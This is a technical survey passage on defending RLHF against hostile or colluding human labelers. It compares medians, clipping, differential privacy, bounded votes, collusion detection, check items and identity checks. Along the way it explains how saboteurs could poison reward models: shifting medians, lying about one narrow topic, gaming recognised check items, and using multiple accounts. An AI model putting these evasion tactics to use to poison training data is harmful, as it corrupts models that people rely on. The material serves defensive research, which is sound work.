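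Suppose the election always follows labeler 1, who likes answer a best and b almost as much. The other nine labelers put b first and a last. Answer a wins with a total reward of about 1, although b would have given about 10. If only two answers can win, nearly all the total reward is lost whenever the labelers value other answers. Choosing the deciding labeler at random doesn't help in the worst case either. Ten labelers may have ten different favourites and share a second choice that they like nearly as much. Each favourite then gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice gives about 10.

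Nor does strategyproofness protect against sabotage. If the labeler who decides everything happens to be hostile, a strategyproof method hands them complete control.

The theorem is less restrictive when a model's behaviour breaks down into separate questions with two answers each. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies a rule that converts each labeler's reported reward into one vote per question and decides each question by majority. Labelers gain nothing by exaggerating, but the rule also discards sincere differences in how strongly they feel. If six labelers gain 0.1 each from an answer and the other four lose 1 each, the answer wins the vote and lowers the total reward by 3.4.

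Medians discourage lying for a similar reason. Suppose a labeler's true weight is 0.4 and the median is 0.25. Reporting 10 leaves the median unchanged, because the labeler's number was already above it, and reporting less than 0.25 can only push the median further from 0.4. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. It also covers groups who lie together, as long as each person wants the median as close as possible to their own ideal on a single scale.

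### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median from a single number to a whole reward function in their Pessimistic Median of MLEs method. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the result of the usual Bradley-Terry fit.

For each labeler, the developer fits d weights, one per feature, using only that labeler's n comparisons, so at this stage a labeler can affect only their own estimate. The developer then draws a confidence set around each estimate, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler was reporting. The region's width shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) as n grows, and it is widest in the directions that the labeler's comparisons tested least.

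Next, the developer picks one point from every labeler's region and takes the median of each weight. Repeating this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians. The developer then finds each policy's lowest reward over that set and chooses the policy whose lowest reward is highest. This last step is the pessimism in the method's name.

In the politeness example, suppose each of the five estimates could be off by 0.15 in either direction. The median then lies between 0.15 and 0.45. Politeness has positive value across that whole range, so the best policy is as polite as possible. If the estimates could be off by 0.4, the median could lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.7. Either extra politeness or extra bluntness could then do harm, so the method selects a neutral tone.

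The first guarantee concerns incentives. Whatever the other labelers do, labeler i can raise their own reward by misreporting by at most the order of

κ_i √(d/n).

Here κ_i measures how badly labeler i's comparisons cover the policies the developer might choose. It is large if some possible policy depends heavily on a feature that hardly varied in those comparisons. Most guarantees of this kind require good coverage of only the best policy, but a liar might steer training towards any policy, so this one requires good coverage of every policy. Labelers cannot inflate κ_i by lying, because it depends on which answers they compared and not on which they preferred. They could inflate it if they wrote the prompts or picked the comparisons themselves.

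If the method could recover each labeler's reported weights exactly, every labeler would do best by labeling honestly. But it estimates those weights from a limited number of comparisons, so a labeler who slightly likes politeness may appear to dislike it, and exaggerating makes that mistake less likely. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons cuts the possible gain from exaggerating to a tenth.

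The second guarantee concerns lost welfare. If all labelers are honest, the chosen policy falls short of the best possible average reward by at most the order of

√(d/k) + k √(d/n).

The term √(d/k) comes from using the median instead of the average, and k√(d/n) comes from errors in the fits. The full bound also contains constants, logarithms and a factor for how well each labeler's data cover the best policy. Without these, the terms for ten features are as follows.

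| Labelers (k) | Comparisons from each (n) | √(d/k) | k√(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.32 | 22 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Adding labelers makes the bound worse unless each of them also gives far more comparisons, and at any realistic scale the bound guarantees nothing. The method may do better than the bound, because the factor k could come from the proof. If several numbers are each off by at most e, their median is also off by at most e, however many there are. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that no method can beat √(d/n) in the worst case, which leaves a gap of a factor k between that limit and the bound.

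The proof of the √(d/k) term relies on a lemma that doesn't always hold. Under the lemma, the median and the average of labelers' weights approach each other as the number of labelers grows. This is true when the weights are symmetric around their average, but not in general. If 70% of labelers give politeness a weight of 0 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.3, however many labelers there are. When weights are this lopsided, using the median can make the result worse even if everyone is honest and the data are unlimited.

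Hao and Duan prove that the loss from using the median can also persist when questions have right answers. In their model, labelers repeatedly state a probability, for example that a road is congested, and the platform later learns the truth from road sensors. Suppose one labeler always gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 while two others always say 0.5. The median is 0.5 every time, so the platform never benefits from the best labeler. Hao and Duan's method gives more weight to labelers who turn out to be accurate. They prove that selfish labelers still do best by being honest under this method, and that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The method needs the truth after each round, which a developer has for check items but not for questions of taste.

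### What the guarantee assumes

Both guarantees from Kleine Buening and colleagues require each labeler's reward to be a weighted sum of known features. They also require a "hyperrectangle" condition, which means that a policy can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range, independently of the others. Politeness and the use of metric units might satisfy this condition, but brevity and thoroughness do not, because a longer answer can usually cover more. When the condition holds, the best policy depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, and a labeler can't gain on one feature by lying about another.

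The guarantees do not cover hostile labelers. The limit on gains matters only to a labeler who wants a gain, and the limit on lost welfare assumes that every labeler is honest or follows a strategy that always serves them at least as well as any other.

An honest majority still gives some protection by keeping each median weight within the range of the honest estimates, apart from errors in the fits. But a small shift in a weight can cause a large change in behaviour. Under the hyperrectangle condition, a median weight of −0.03 leads to the bluntest possible policy and one of 0.03 to the politest. Twenty hostile labelers in a crowd of a hundred could shift the median by 0.06, which is enough to switch from one policy to the other. The switch does little harm to the honest labelers' average reward if their average weight is also near zero, as it is when their tastes are symmetric.

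### Clipping each labeler's contribution

A developer who trains one shared model has no separate estimates to take a median of, but can still limit each labeler's influence. Training changes the model in small steps, each following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would fit the labels better. The developer averages the gradient over each labeler's labels, shortens any average longer than a fixed length C, and then takes the mean across labelers.

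Clipping the five politeness numbers at 0.5 reduces the report of 10 to 0.5 and the mean from 2.2 to 0.3. This limit leaves the four honest numbers unchanged because they are all below 0.5, but a limit of 0.2 would cut their mean from 0.25 to 0.175. The developer therefore has to guess how large honest labelers' numbers will be, and a tight limit reduces the influence of those with strong views.

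*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) clips the gradient of each comparison, which suits its aim of hiding individual records. As with R3M, a limit on single labels would not stop one labeler's false labels from adding up. The gradients in reward learning are also already limited in size, so clipping rarely changes them much.

Even clipping by labeler limits one person's influence only within each step. With k labelers and a clipping threshold of C, changing all of one person's labels can alter a step by at most 2C/k times the step size, but those labels can push the model in the same direction over thousands of steps.

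### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

User-level differential privacy limits a labeler's effect on the whole of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one labeler's labels. Training is (ε, δ)-private if, for every possible set of outcomes,

P(outcome with D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with D′) + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise that the developer adds during training, and δ is tiny. The definition was meant to stop outsiders from working out what a labeler said, but it also limits the effect a hostile labeler can have. Suppose a finished chatbot would have a 1% chance of recommending a certain fraudulent product if the labeler were honest. The table gives the highest chance the labeler could produce by lying, ignoring δ.

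| ε | One account | Two accounts | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% | over 99% |
| 3 | 20% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 8 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A person with g accounts has an allowance of about gε, because the factor e^ε applies once for each account. The guarantee is therefore useful against sabotage only when ε is small and each person has few accounts.

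In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured how this protection affects the quality of a model's summaries. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 labelers, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those of the model before RLHF. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so the feedback had made the models worse. At ε = 8, their own method won 63% of the time with one small model, up from 39% at ε = 3, but the formal guarantee at ε = 8 puts almost no limit on how far one labeler can move the result.

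In this test, then, the loss from a guarantee strong enough to restrain a saboteur outweighed the benefit of the feedback. The loss should be smaller in larger projects. Zhang and colleagues proved an error bound in which the part due to noise shrinks in proportion to the number of labelers, so ten times as many labelers could support an ε a tenth as large for the same loss. An actual attack may also achieve much less than the formal limit allows, but the experiments included no hostile labelers.

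Their method adds less noise than plain clipping because it first removes outliers. At each step it draws a batch of labelers and compares each labeler's average gradient with the others. It keeps labelers whose gradients are close to those of at least two thirds of the batch and removes labelers whose gradients are close to those of fewer than half, much as in the filter of Konstantinov and colleagues. With 50 comparisons per labeler and ε = 3, the noise was 0.46, compared with 1.18 for clipping.

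This design gives hostile labelers another way to do harm, because training stops if fewer than about 80% of the pairs of labelers in a batch have gradients close to each other. If 12% of the labelers agree on gradients far from everyone else's, only about 79% of pairs are close even when all the honest labelers agree, so a fairly small group could halt the training. Honest disagreement might also halt it, since the analysis assumes that every labeler has the same reward function.

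### Votes with a fixed maximum influence

How far a hostile labeler can move a median depends on the honest labels. If a hundred labelers say 0 and another hundred say 1, one more who says 1 moves the median to 1. If nobody else has judged an item, the hostile labeler's label is the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter requirement called Lipschitz resilience, under which removing any one labeler must change each score by at most a chosen amount L. F hostile labelers can then move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median meets this requirement.

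Their regularised median does. It is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − θ_1| + |z − θ_2| + … + |z − θ_N|,

where θ_i is voter i's score. Without the first term, this gives the ordinary median. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is, while the first term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. When L is 0.1, a lone voter who reports 10 can raise the result only to 0.1, where the two forces balance. In the case of the two equal camps, the extra labeler moves the result from 0 to 0.1.

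The next table applies each of the rules to the politeness example.

| Rule | Four honest labelers only | Fifth reports 10 | Fifth reports −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 2.20 | −1.80 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mean after clipping at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Regularised median, L = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The regularised median is the only rule here that is inaccurate when everyone is honest, because it pulls the result towards zero. The pull is strong when few people vote. With L at 0.1, the result can't reach 1 with fewer than ten voters, even if they all agree. In large crowds the pull hardly matters, but the limit on each voter's influence also gives little protection. A thousand hostile voters could in principle move a score by 100, and only the honest majority stops them. The regularised median is therefore most useful where honest votes are sparse.

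Allouah and colleagues also offer a clipped mean, which equals the ordinary mean once enough honest people take part. It clips every score to a range around the regularised median, and the range widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and L is 0.1, the two means are equal from 80 voters onwards.

The complete voting system, Mehestan, first puts everybody's scores on a common scale, because one person's 7 may be another's 9. It does this by comparing voters who scored the same items, so a hostile voter can distort the scale of other people's scores. Mehestan uses a limit of L/7 for each combining operation to keep the total effect within L.

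The guarantee that Mehestan recovers unanimous opinions can require many voters. If the true scores of four items are −2, −1, 1 and 2 and L is 0.1, the guarantee holds with 1,280 voters per item, and halving L doubles that number. But in simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, a limit of 0.1 lowered accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest, and clearly helped when some voters submitted identical random scores for every item.

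### Bounded votes in use on Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where people compare two YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that has combined these comparisons since September 2023. By the paper's 2024 revision, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video had appeared in about 11, so a few hostile users could easily outnumber the honest ones on a particular video.

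Solidago fits a separate set of scores to each user's comparisons, adjusts the scales, and combines the scores with a version of the regularised median, with L set to 0.1. This version uses a quantile other than the median, to favour videos that most users find good over videos that half of them love and half dislike. Accounts also have different voting rights, depending on how much the system trusts them. In the combining step, a user with a full vote can move a video's score from 0 to at most about 10 on the displayed scale, which runs from −100 to 100.

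In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, so the protection makes scores less accurate in honest communities. Solidago doesn't provide differential privacy because it adds no noise to the displayed scores, but Allouah and colleagues show that adding noise proportional to L would provide it.

Tournesol uses this rule only to rank videos, but a developer could also use it in RLHF. Each labeler's own reward model would score every candidate answer, and the regularised median would combine the scores. One hostile labeler could then raise a bad answer's combined score by at most L and lower a good one's by at most the same amount. If the language model always gave the answer with the highest combined score, that answer would be at most 2L worse than the best one, as measured by the other labelers' combined scores. With L at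 0.1 and five hostile labelers, the gap would be at most one point. A one-point gap gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred, instead of an even chance.

This limit applies to the finished model as well as the estimates, but it holds only if the reward models share no parts that hostile labels can affect.

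## When hostile labelers may be the majority, or one person holds many accounts

The votes, medians, filters and reliability scores described so far can all fail if more than half of the accounts act together against the honest ones. A developer who relies on an honest majority must therefore make sure that the accounts belong to separate people. If most of those people may be hostile, the developer needs some other evidence about the right labels.

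### Why most guarantees stop at half

Suppose ten labelers answer the same yes-or-no questions. Five are honest, and each independently gets 10% of the questions wrong. The other five are hostile and have agreed to follow an answer key that is wrong on a quarter of the questions, but each independently departs from it by mistake on 10% of the questions.

| Pair of labelers | Share of questions on which they agree |
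|---|---|
| Two honest | 82% |
| Two hostile | 82% |
| One honest, one hostile | 66% |

Two honest labelers agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which adds up to 82%. Two hostile labelers agree equally often, because they follow their key as closely as the honest ones follow the truth. The developer can see two groups, but nothing in the labels shows which key is true, and asking more questions won't help. If a sixth hostile labeler joins, a developer who trusts the larger group will adopt the false key.

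This problem is separate from the sign ambiguity of reliability scores. The hostile labelers here are right 70% of the time, so nobody's labels are reversed overall.

Methods can get close to the limit of one half. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, give one that copes with almost half of the labelers colluding in any way they like. It starts from how often each pair of labelers agrees. If labelers j and k are wrong at rates e_j and e_k, then

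P(j and k agree) = 1 − e_j − e_k + 2 e_j e_k + 2 c_jk,

where c_jk is zero if the two make their mistakes independently, and positive if they tend to be wrong on the same items.

The developer can count the agreements but doesn't know the error rates or the values of c, so the method looks for at least n/2 + 2 labelers, out of n, who are right more often than wrong and whose mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Only one set of error rates can fit, because any two groups of that size share at least four members, and the developer can calculate the error rates of three such labelers from how often they agree with each other. If each pair of the three agrees on 82% of items, then (1 − 2e)² = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, so each one's error rate e is 10%. Everyone else's error rate follows from how often they agree with one of the three.

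When only half of the labelers are independent, two candidate groups may have no members in common. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct such a case, in which two solutions fit the same agreement rates, with a different half of the crowd being accurate in each.

In their guarantee, the bound on the error of the estimates grows with the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates, so halving the bound can take 256 times as many shared items. The guarantee also holds only if each honest labeler is equally likely to err on every item. If some items are hard for everybody, honest labelers' mistakes coincide too, which looks like collusion.

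### When labelers share few items

In a large project, most pairs of labelers have labeled few or no items in common. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) presents a method for this case. For yes-or-no questions, it gives each labeler a skill of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right, so a perfect labeler has a skill of 1 and one who guesses at random has a skill of 0. If two labelers err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their skills.

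Each partner therefore provides an estimate of a labeler's skill. If the partner's skill is 0.8 and the product of the two skills is 0.64, the labeler's skill is 0.64/0.8, or 0.8. A hostile partner can make this estimate wildly wrong, so the method drops the F highest and F lowest estimates and averages the rest. It repeats this for every labeler until the estimates stop changing. The method recovers the honest labelers' skills if no labeler has more than F hostile partners and the network of labelers linked by shared items is well enough connected.

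When the developer pairs labelers at random, this guarantee eventually fails for any fixed hostile share as the crowd grows. Among n labelers, it tolerates a hostile share of about 1/(2 log log n). That share falls slowly, from about 23% for ten thousand labelers to 16% for ten billion, which is more than the population of the Earth. These figures are rough because the theorem describes very large networks.

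The method did better than that in tests. Ma and Olshevsky added hostile labelers to 17 public datasets, and their method made fewer errors than a dozen others on 16 of them. On several large datasets, it was the only one to withstand a crowd that was about half hostile. In their simulations, hostile labelers did the most harm when they coordinated closely and labeled the same items as many other people. This is another reason for the developer to decide who labels which items.

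### One trusted labeler instead of a majority

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, present a method that can handle more than half of the labelers being hostile. They first sort labelers into two groups without deciding which is honest, then choose between the groups using outside knowledge, either that most labelers are honest or that one particular labeler is.

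The sorting relies on Dawid and Skene's tables of error rates. With K categories, each table has K² entries, which determine how often an honest labeler agrees with each of the others. The agreement patterns of honest labelers are therefore combinations of at most K² basic patterns, however many labelers there are. Colluders agree with one another in ways that the tables don't account for. The method needs more than K² honest labelers to identify the honest pattern, so with three categories, ten honest labelers out of sixty could be enough in principle. But Traganitis and Giannakis leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so ten is not guaranteed to be enough.

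In the earlier example with ten labelers, one trusted labeler is enough to tell which group is honest. It is the group that contains that person, even if the other group is larger.

The method assumes that hostile labelers can see the items but not the honest labelers' labels. If they could see those labels, they could copy honest labelers' individual mistakes and pass as members of the honest group. A developer should therefore hide each labeler's labels from the others during labeling.

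In simulations with sixty labelers, three categories and 5,000 items, the method almost perfectly detected hostile labelers who all gave the same false label on half of the items and told the truth on the rest. Colluders who made ordinary mistakes on the rest were harder to find. When they made up 30% of the crowd and falsified only a small share of the items, the method put everybody in one group and detected nobody. A coordinated attack on a narrow subject could therefore escape detection. On six real datasets with simulated colluders added, the version with one trusted labeler was generally the most accurate, including when most labelers were hostile.

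After the sorting, the method merges the suspected group's labels into a single set and counts it as one more labeler, rather than discarding the group. If the sorting is right, fifty colluders together count as one labeler.

### Replacing the majority with the developer's own ratings

A stronger result covers hostile labelers who know how the honest ones behave. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider n labelers who rate n items for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A share α of the labelers is reliable, meaning their ratings match the developer's on average and their errors are independent. The rest can do anything. Each labeler rates at most k randomly assigned items, and the developer rates k₀ items. The aim is to pick the best share β of the items.

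The theorem requires k to be at least on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) and k₀ to be at least on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). With at least 99% probability, the method then picks items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best items. Neither formula contains n, so the work for each labeler and for the developer does not grow with the size of the project.

The proof relies on reliable labelers agreeing about which items are good, so that they form one large cluster. If α is 20%, at most five separate clusters can be that large. Hostile labelers can build four convincing ones, for instance by copying the reliable labelers' pattern with the items shuffled, and no analysis of the labels would show which of the five is genuine. The developer can identify the genuine cluster by rating some items and checking which cluster agrees with those ratings.

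Finding the clusters is the hard part. If there are 100,000 items and each labeler rates 200, two labelers share 0.4 items on average, so the developer can't compare their ratings directly. The method instead fills in a table with a row for each labeler, marking the items that person would place among the best. It chooses a table that fits the actual ratings and whose rows repeat only a few patterns. It then scores every row against the developer's ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction α of the rows, and selects the final items from that average.

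Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that hostile ratings can distort the rows of reliable labelers, because the limit on the number of patterns applies to the whole table. But their theorem bounds the damage to the final selection, which is what the developer cares about. A separate limit on how many items each row can mark as good stops a labeler from gaining influence by giving extreme ratings to everything.

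The next table gives the values of the two formulas, without their constants, for a developer who wants the better half of the items (β = 0.5) and accepts a loss of 0.2 in average quality.

| Reliable share α | Ratings per labeler | Ratings by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20,000 | 160 |
| 20% | 160,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,250,000 | 230 |

The developer has to do only a modest amount of work, close to the theoretical minimum. Labelers have to do far more than most people would, though Steinhardt and colleagues think their formula for this amount can probably be improved. The theorem shows that an honest majority isn't necessary, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how much work to ask of labelers.

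Where the groups are easy to see, the same idea takes few judgments from the developer. Suppose six hostile labelers follow one key and four honest labelers follow another. If the developer judges five items on which the groups disagree, and is right only 90% of the time, most of those judgments will still match the true key in more than 99% of cases. But "reliable" here means agreeing with the developer. On questions of taste, this procedure selects the people who share the developer's taste, even if everyone is honest.

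### How many check items a labeler needs

A set of check items tests each labeler separately. Suppose a good labeler is right 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. With ten check items, the good labeler gets nine right on average and the bad one six, but their scores can overlap by chance. The table gives the risk of rejecting a good labeler and the risk of accepting a bad one.

| Check items | Pass mark | Good labeler fails | Bad labeler passes |
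|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 16 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 40 | 31 | 0.5% | 1.6% |

A test of twenty items keeps the risks of passing a bad labeler and failing a good one near 5%, but twenty can still be too few if bad labelers are rare. Among 10,000 labelers of whom 5% are bad, about 475 bad ones and 410 good ones would fail, so nearly half of those who failed would be good labelers. A second test for those who fail would clear most of the good ones.

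Check items lose their value once labelers recognise them, because a hostile labeler can then answer them correctly and lie elsewhere. If the bad labeler in the example recognises half of the items, their expected score rises from 60% to 80%, and their chance of passing the twenty-item test rises from 5% to 63%. Labelers are likely to recognise items from a small set that is reused for months, especially when they talk to one another.

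Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by having the developer rate ordinary items after the labelers have finished. Labelers can't tell in advance which items the developer will rate, so they can't treat those items differently. But each rating tests only the labelers who judged that item, so the developer needs more ratings.

Check items can also differ from the usual work. Burke and Klein (2021) raise this objection in *Confident in the Crowd* and note that labelers may change after the test. They propose scoring labelers continuously against the crowd's consensus and consulting known experts, who cost five times as much, when the crowd's answer remains uncertain. In simulations this was more accurate than a plain majority vote, but it would not help against a coordinated majority. Such a majority produces confident false answers, so the system would never consult the experts and would lower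 honest labelers' scores for disagreeing.

### When accounts and people don't match

Every limit discussed so far applies per account, so one person with nine accounts gets nine votes and can submit nine times as many labels as the cap allows. Paid labeling makes this worse, because the attacker earns money from each account instead of paying for it.

Someone who buys a labeler's account inherits its history, including the reliability score that the previous owner earned. To the developer, the sale looks like a change in one labeler's behaviour.

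Sharing an account causes a different error. If three people use one account, their labels share one identifier, so one hostile user can spoil the estimate of the other two.

Labelers who pass their work to the same language model create the opposite problem, because many real people then submit one model's judgments. Suppose eleven labelers vote on each item, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of items. If six of them instead submit answers from one language model that is also right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong whenever the model is, on 10% of items. The six affect the vote as a coordinated majority would, even if none of them intends harm.

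### Reported cases

Most documented cases involve people who wanted to be paid for little work, not saboteurs. But these cases still show how easily one person could gain extra votes.

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc. into a programme in which the data-labeling company Scale AI did work for Google's models. Internal documents described large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. Some contributors came back after Scale AI had removed them. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees some projects required, and that another team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before customers received the data.

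Workers continued to use language models after that. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox in 2026 that employers had dismissed people for having AI do their work, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Confirming it is difficult. An internal document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead of using AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable.

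Online surveys face the same problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and passed a wide range of quality checks. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

That experiment measured what an automated respondent can do, not how many there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. A separate study, also with authors from Prolific, found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data. An outside researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* praised that analysis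 but described coordinated human fraud as part of a broader problem. The reports from contractors are more direct evidence about training data, and they suggest that a developer should expect some automated labels in any large paid project.

### Identity checks

An identity check compares a person with an official document. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale AI's labeling platform, Outlier, may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements. On some projects, Outlier also captures the worker's screen about once a minute.

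Identity checks make duplicate accounts harder to open, but a hostile person with a valid passport passes them. So does someone who signs up honestly and later sells the account or hands the work to a language model. Repeating the check catches some sold accounts. Screen captures may catch some automation, but they can also record private messages and information about other people.

Searching for duplicates is harder than matching one face with one document. Outlier reportedly has more than 900,000 contributors. If a system wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, an honest applicant compared with all of them would match 0.9 strangers on average. A match should therefore lead to a human review, not an automatic ban. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that exposed Scale AI files showed some workers had been banned by mistake.

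The checks also collect far more personal data than a pseudonymous record of labels contains. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with European regulators. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said verification and monitoring prevent fraud and protect clients. No regulator has found wrongdoing.

### Limits on accounts

Capping the number of labels per account, or the weight given to busy accounts, doesn't require labelers to provide personal documents, but it assumes that the busiest labelers aren't also the best.

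Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested that assumption by dividing the weight of each label by the estimated probability that its labeler would answer the item. On two of their four real datasets, people who answered more items were less accurate, and some of the busiest did no better than guessing. With only two labels per item, the reweighting raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 76.9% to 80.9% on one of these datasets and from 78.9% to 82.5% on the other. It made little difference on the remaining two, where activity and accuracy were almost unrelated, and it made the results worse in simulations where busy labelers were more accurate. A developer can't tell whether busy labelers are more or less accurate without knowing some right answers, so check items are useful here too.

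A limit on labels also gives people a reason to open a second account. The developer can restrict the number of accounts per device or payment destination, but families and people in shared workplaces may lose access. Excluding whole countries is cruder still. It shuts out honest labelers along with spammers and narrows the range of people whose judgments train the model. The memos in Inc.'s investigation called for refusing or removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

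### Grouping accounts that behave alike

The developer can also look for accounts whose labels match too closely. Two independent labelers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no items, while two accounts run by one person might agree on, say, 97%.

With 50 shared items, flagging every pair that agrees on at least 47 would catch about 94% of such duplicates. It would also flag 1.4% of honest pairs, which among ten thousand labelers means nearly 700,000 false alarms. With 200 shared items and a threshold of 188, it would catch about 99% of duplicates and raise only about thirty false alarms. But every labeler would then have to judge the same 200 items, and many labelers judge no more than that in total. A realistic procedure would compare labelers on a small set of shared items first, then give more shared items only to the pairs that look suspicious.

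Grouping labelers whose labels are similar can detect what an identity check misses. If fifty verified people all submit the answers of one language model, their labels will be unusually similar, and it is fair to count them as one labeler because they supply only one labeler's evidence. But honest people who share a background or a strong opinion also give similar labels. Merging them would take away most of their influence, which is a serious mistake if they are the only people who understand a subject.

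| Measure | Works best against | Misses | Honest people it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | One person opening many accounts | Sold accounts, automated work, hostile people with valid documents | People without documents, people the system confuses with strangers |
| Account limits | Flooding from a few accounts | A person with many accounts | Accurate labelers who do a lot of work, people who share devices |
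| Grouping by behaviour | Copied or automated labels | Colluders who agree only on a few items | Minorities with similar views |

A developer doesn't have to verify everyone to the same standard. A few dozen people whom the developer employs directly, or has checked in person, could serve as the trusted labeler in Traganitis and Giannakis's method, or supply the ratings that Steinhardt and colleagues' method needs from the developer. The other accounts could then belong to anyone, and most could even be hostile, as long as the developer trains only on labels from groups that agree with the verified people. The verified people would have to cover every language and subject in the project, since a group that labels English answers honestly may still lie about Icelandic ones.

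## Labelers who are hostile only sometimes, and labelers who honestly disagree

A single reliability score is enough to describe a labeler who is equally trustworthy on every subject, provided every question has one right answer. But a hostile labeler who lies about only one subject gets a score that is too high, and an honest labeler with unusual views gets one that is too low. If the honest labeler's score falls below zero, the training program reverses their labels.

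### Sabotage of one topic

Suppose a labeler is right 90% of the time but reverses every judgment on one topic, say a particular medicine, which makes up 5% of the work. They are right on only 10% of those items, so their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A test of 100 check items has a standard error of about three points, so it can easily miss a fall from 90% to 86%. About one in eight honest labelers with 90% accuracy would score 86 or lower by chance. To keep the risks of failing an honest labeler and passing this hostile one both near 5%, a developer would need about 700 check items.

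A test that marks each topic separately does much better. The table assumes twenty equally common topics.

| Check items | Pass mark | Honest labeler fails | Hostile labeler passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, marked together | 87 right | 12% | about 45% |
| 100, five per topic | 3 of 5 on every topic | 16% | under 1% |
| 200, ten per topic | 5 of 10 on every topic | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last test is accurate, but it uses as many check items as the total number of labels that many labelers give. It also works only if the developer's list of topics includes the labeler's target. Someone who lies whenever a prompt mentions a certain company could pass on all twenty topics, because the company might appear in only one of the fifty items for each topic.

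On a narrow topic, an honest majority in the workforce also may not mean an honest majority among the people who label that topic. If five people out of a workforce of 1,000 label the items about the medicine, three hostile labelers can decide the results, although they make up only 0.3% of the workforce. Reliability scores don't prevent this. Suppose the hostile labelers each have a score of 0.86 and the honest ones 0.90. In the one-number version of Dawid and Skene's method, each hostile vote then multiplies the odds of its answer by 6.1, and each honest vote by 9. Three hostile votes against two honest ones give odds of 6.1³ to 9², or almost 3 to 1, in favour of the false answer. Taking the median of the five labels fails too, because three labelers acting together can set it.

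Random assignment is a strong defence when anyone can do the work. If the developer draws five labelers for each item from all 1,000, the chance that a given item gets all three hostile labelers is about one in seventeen million. Random assignment helps much less when only a few people are qualified to judge an item.

### Estimating reliability topic by topic

The natural remedy is to keep a separate score for each labeler on each topic. Hosseini and colleagues propose something similar for TriTrust-PBRL, which is to let trust vary with the situation. They warn that one trust value per labeler can be too simple, since a person may judge clearly different clips well and nearly identical ones badly.

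Estimating a labeler's accuracy separately for each topic leaves few labels per estimate. A labeler with 200 labels spread evenly over twenty topics has only ten on each. If their accuracy is near 90%, the standard error rises from about 2 percentage points overall to about 9 on each topic. A common compromise is partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a shared average. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how language researchers model disagreement, reports that this worked best when the average was taken across labelers. Partial pooling can also be used within one labeler's record, pulling the estimate for each topic towards that labeler's average across topics.

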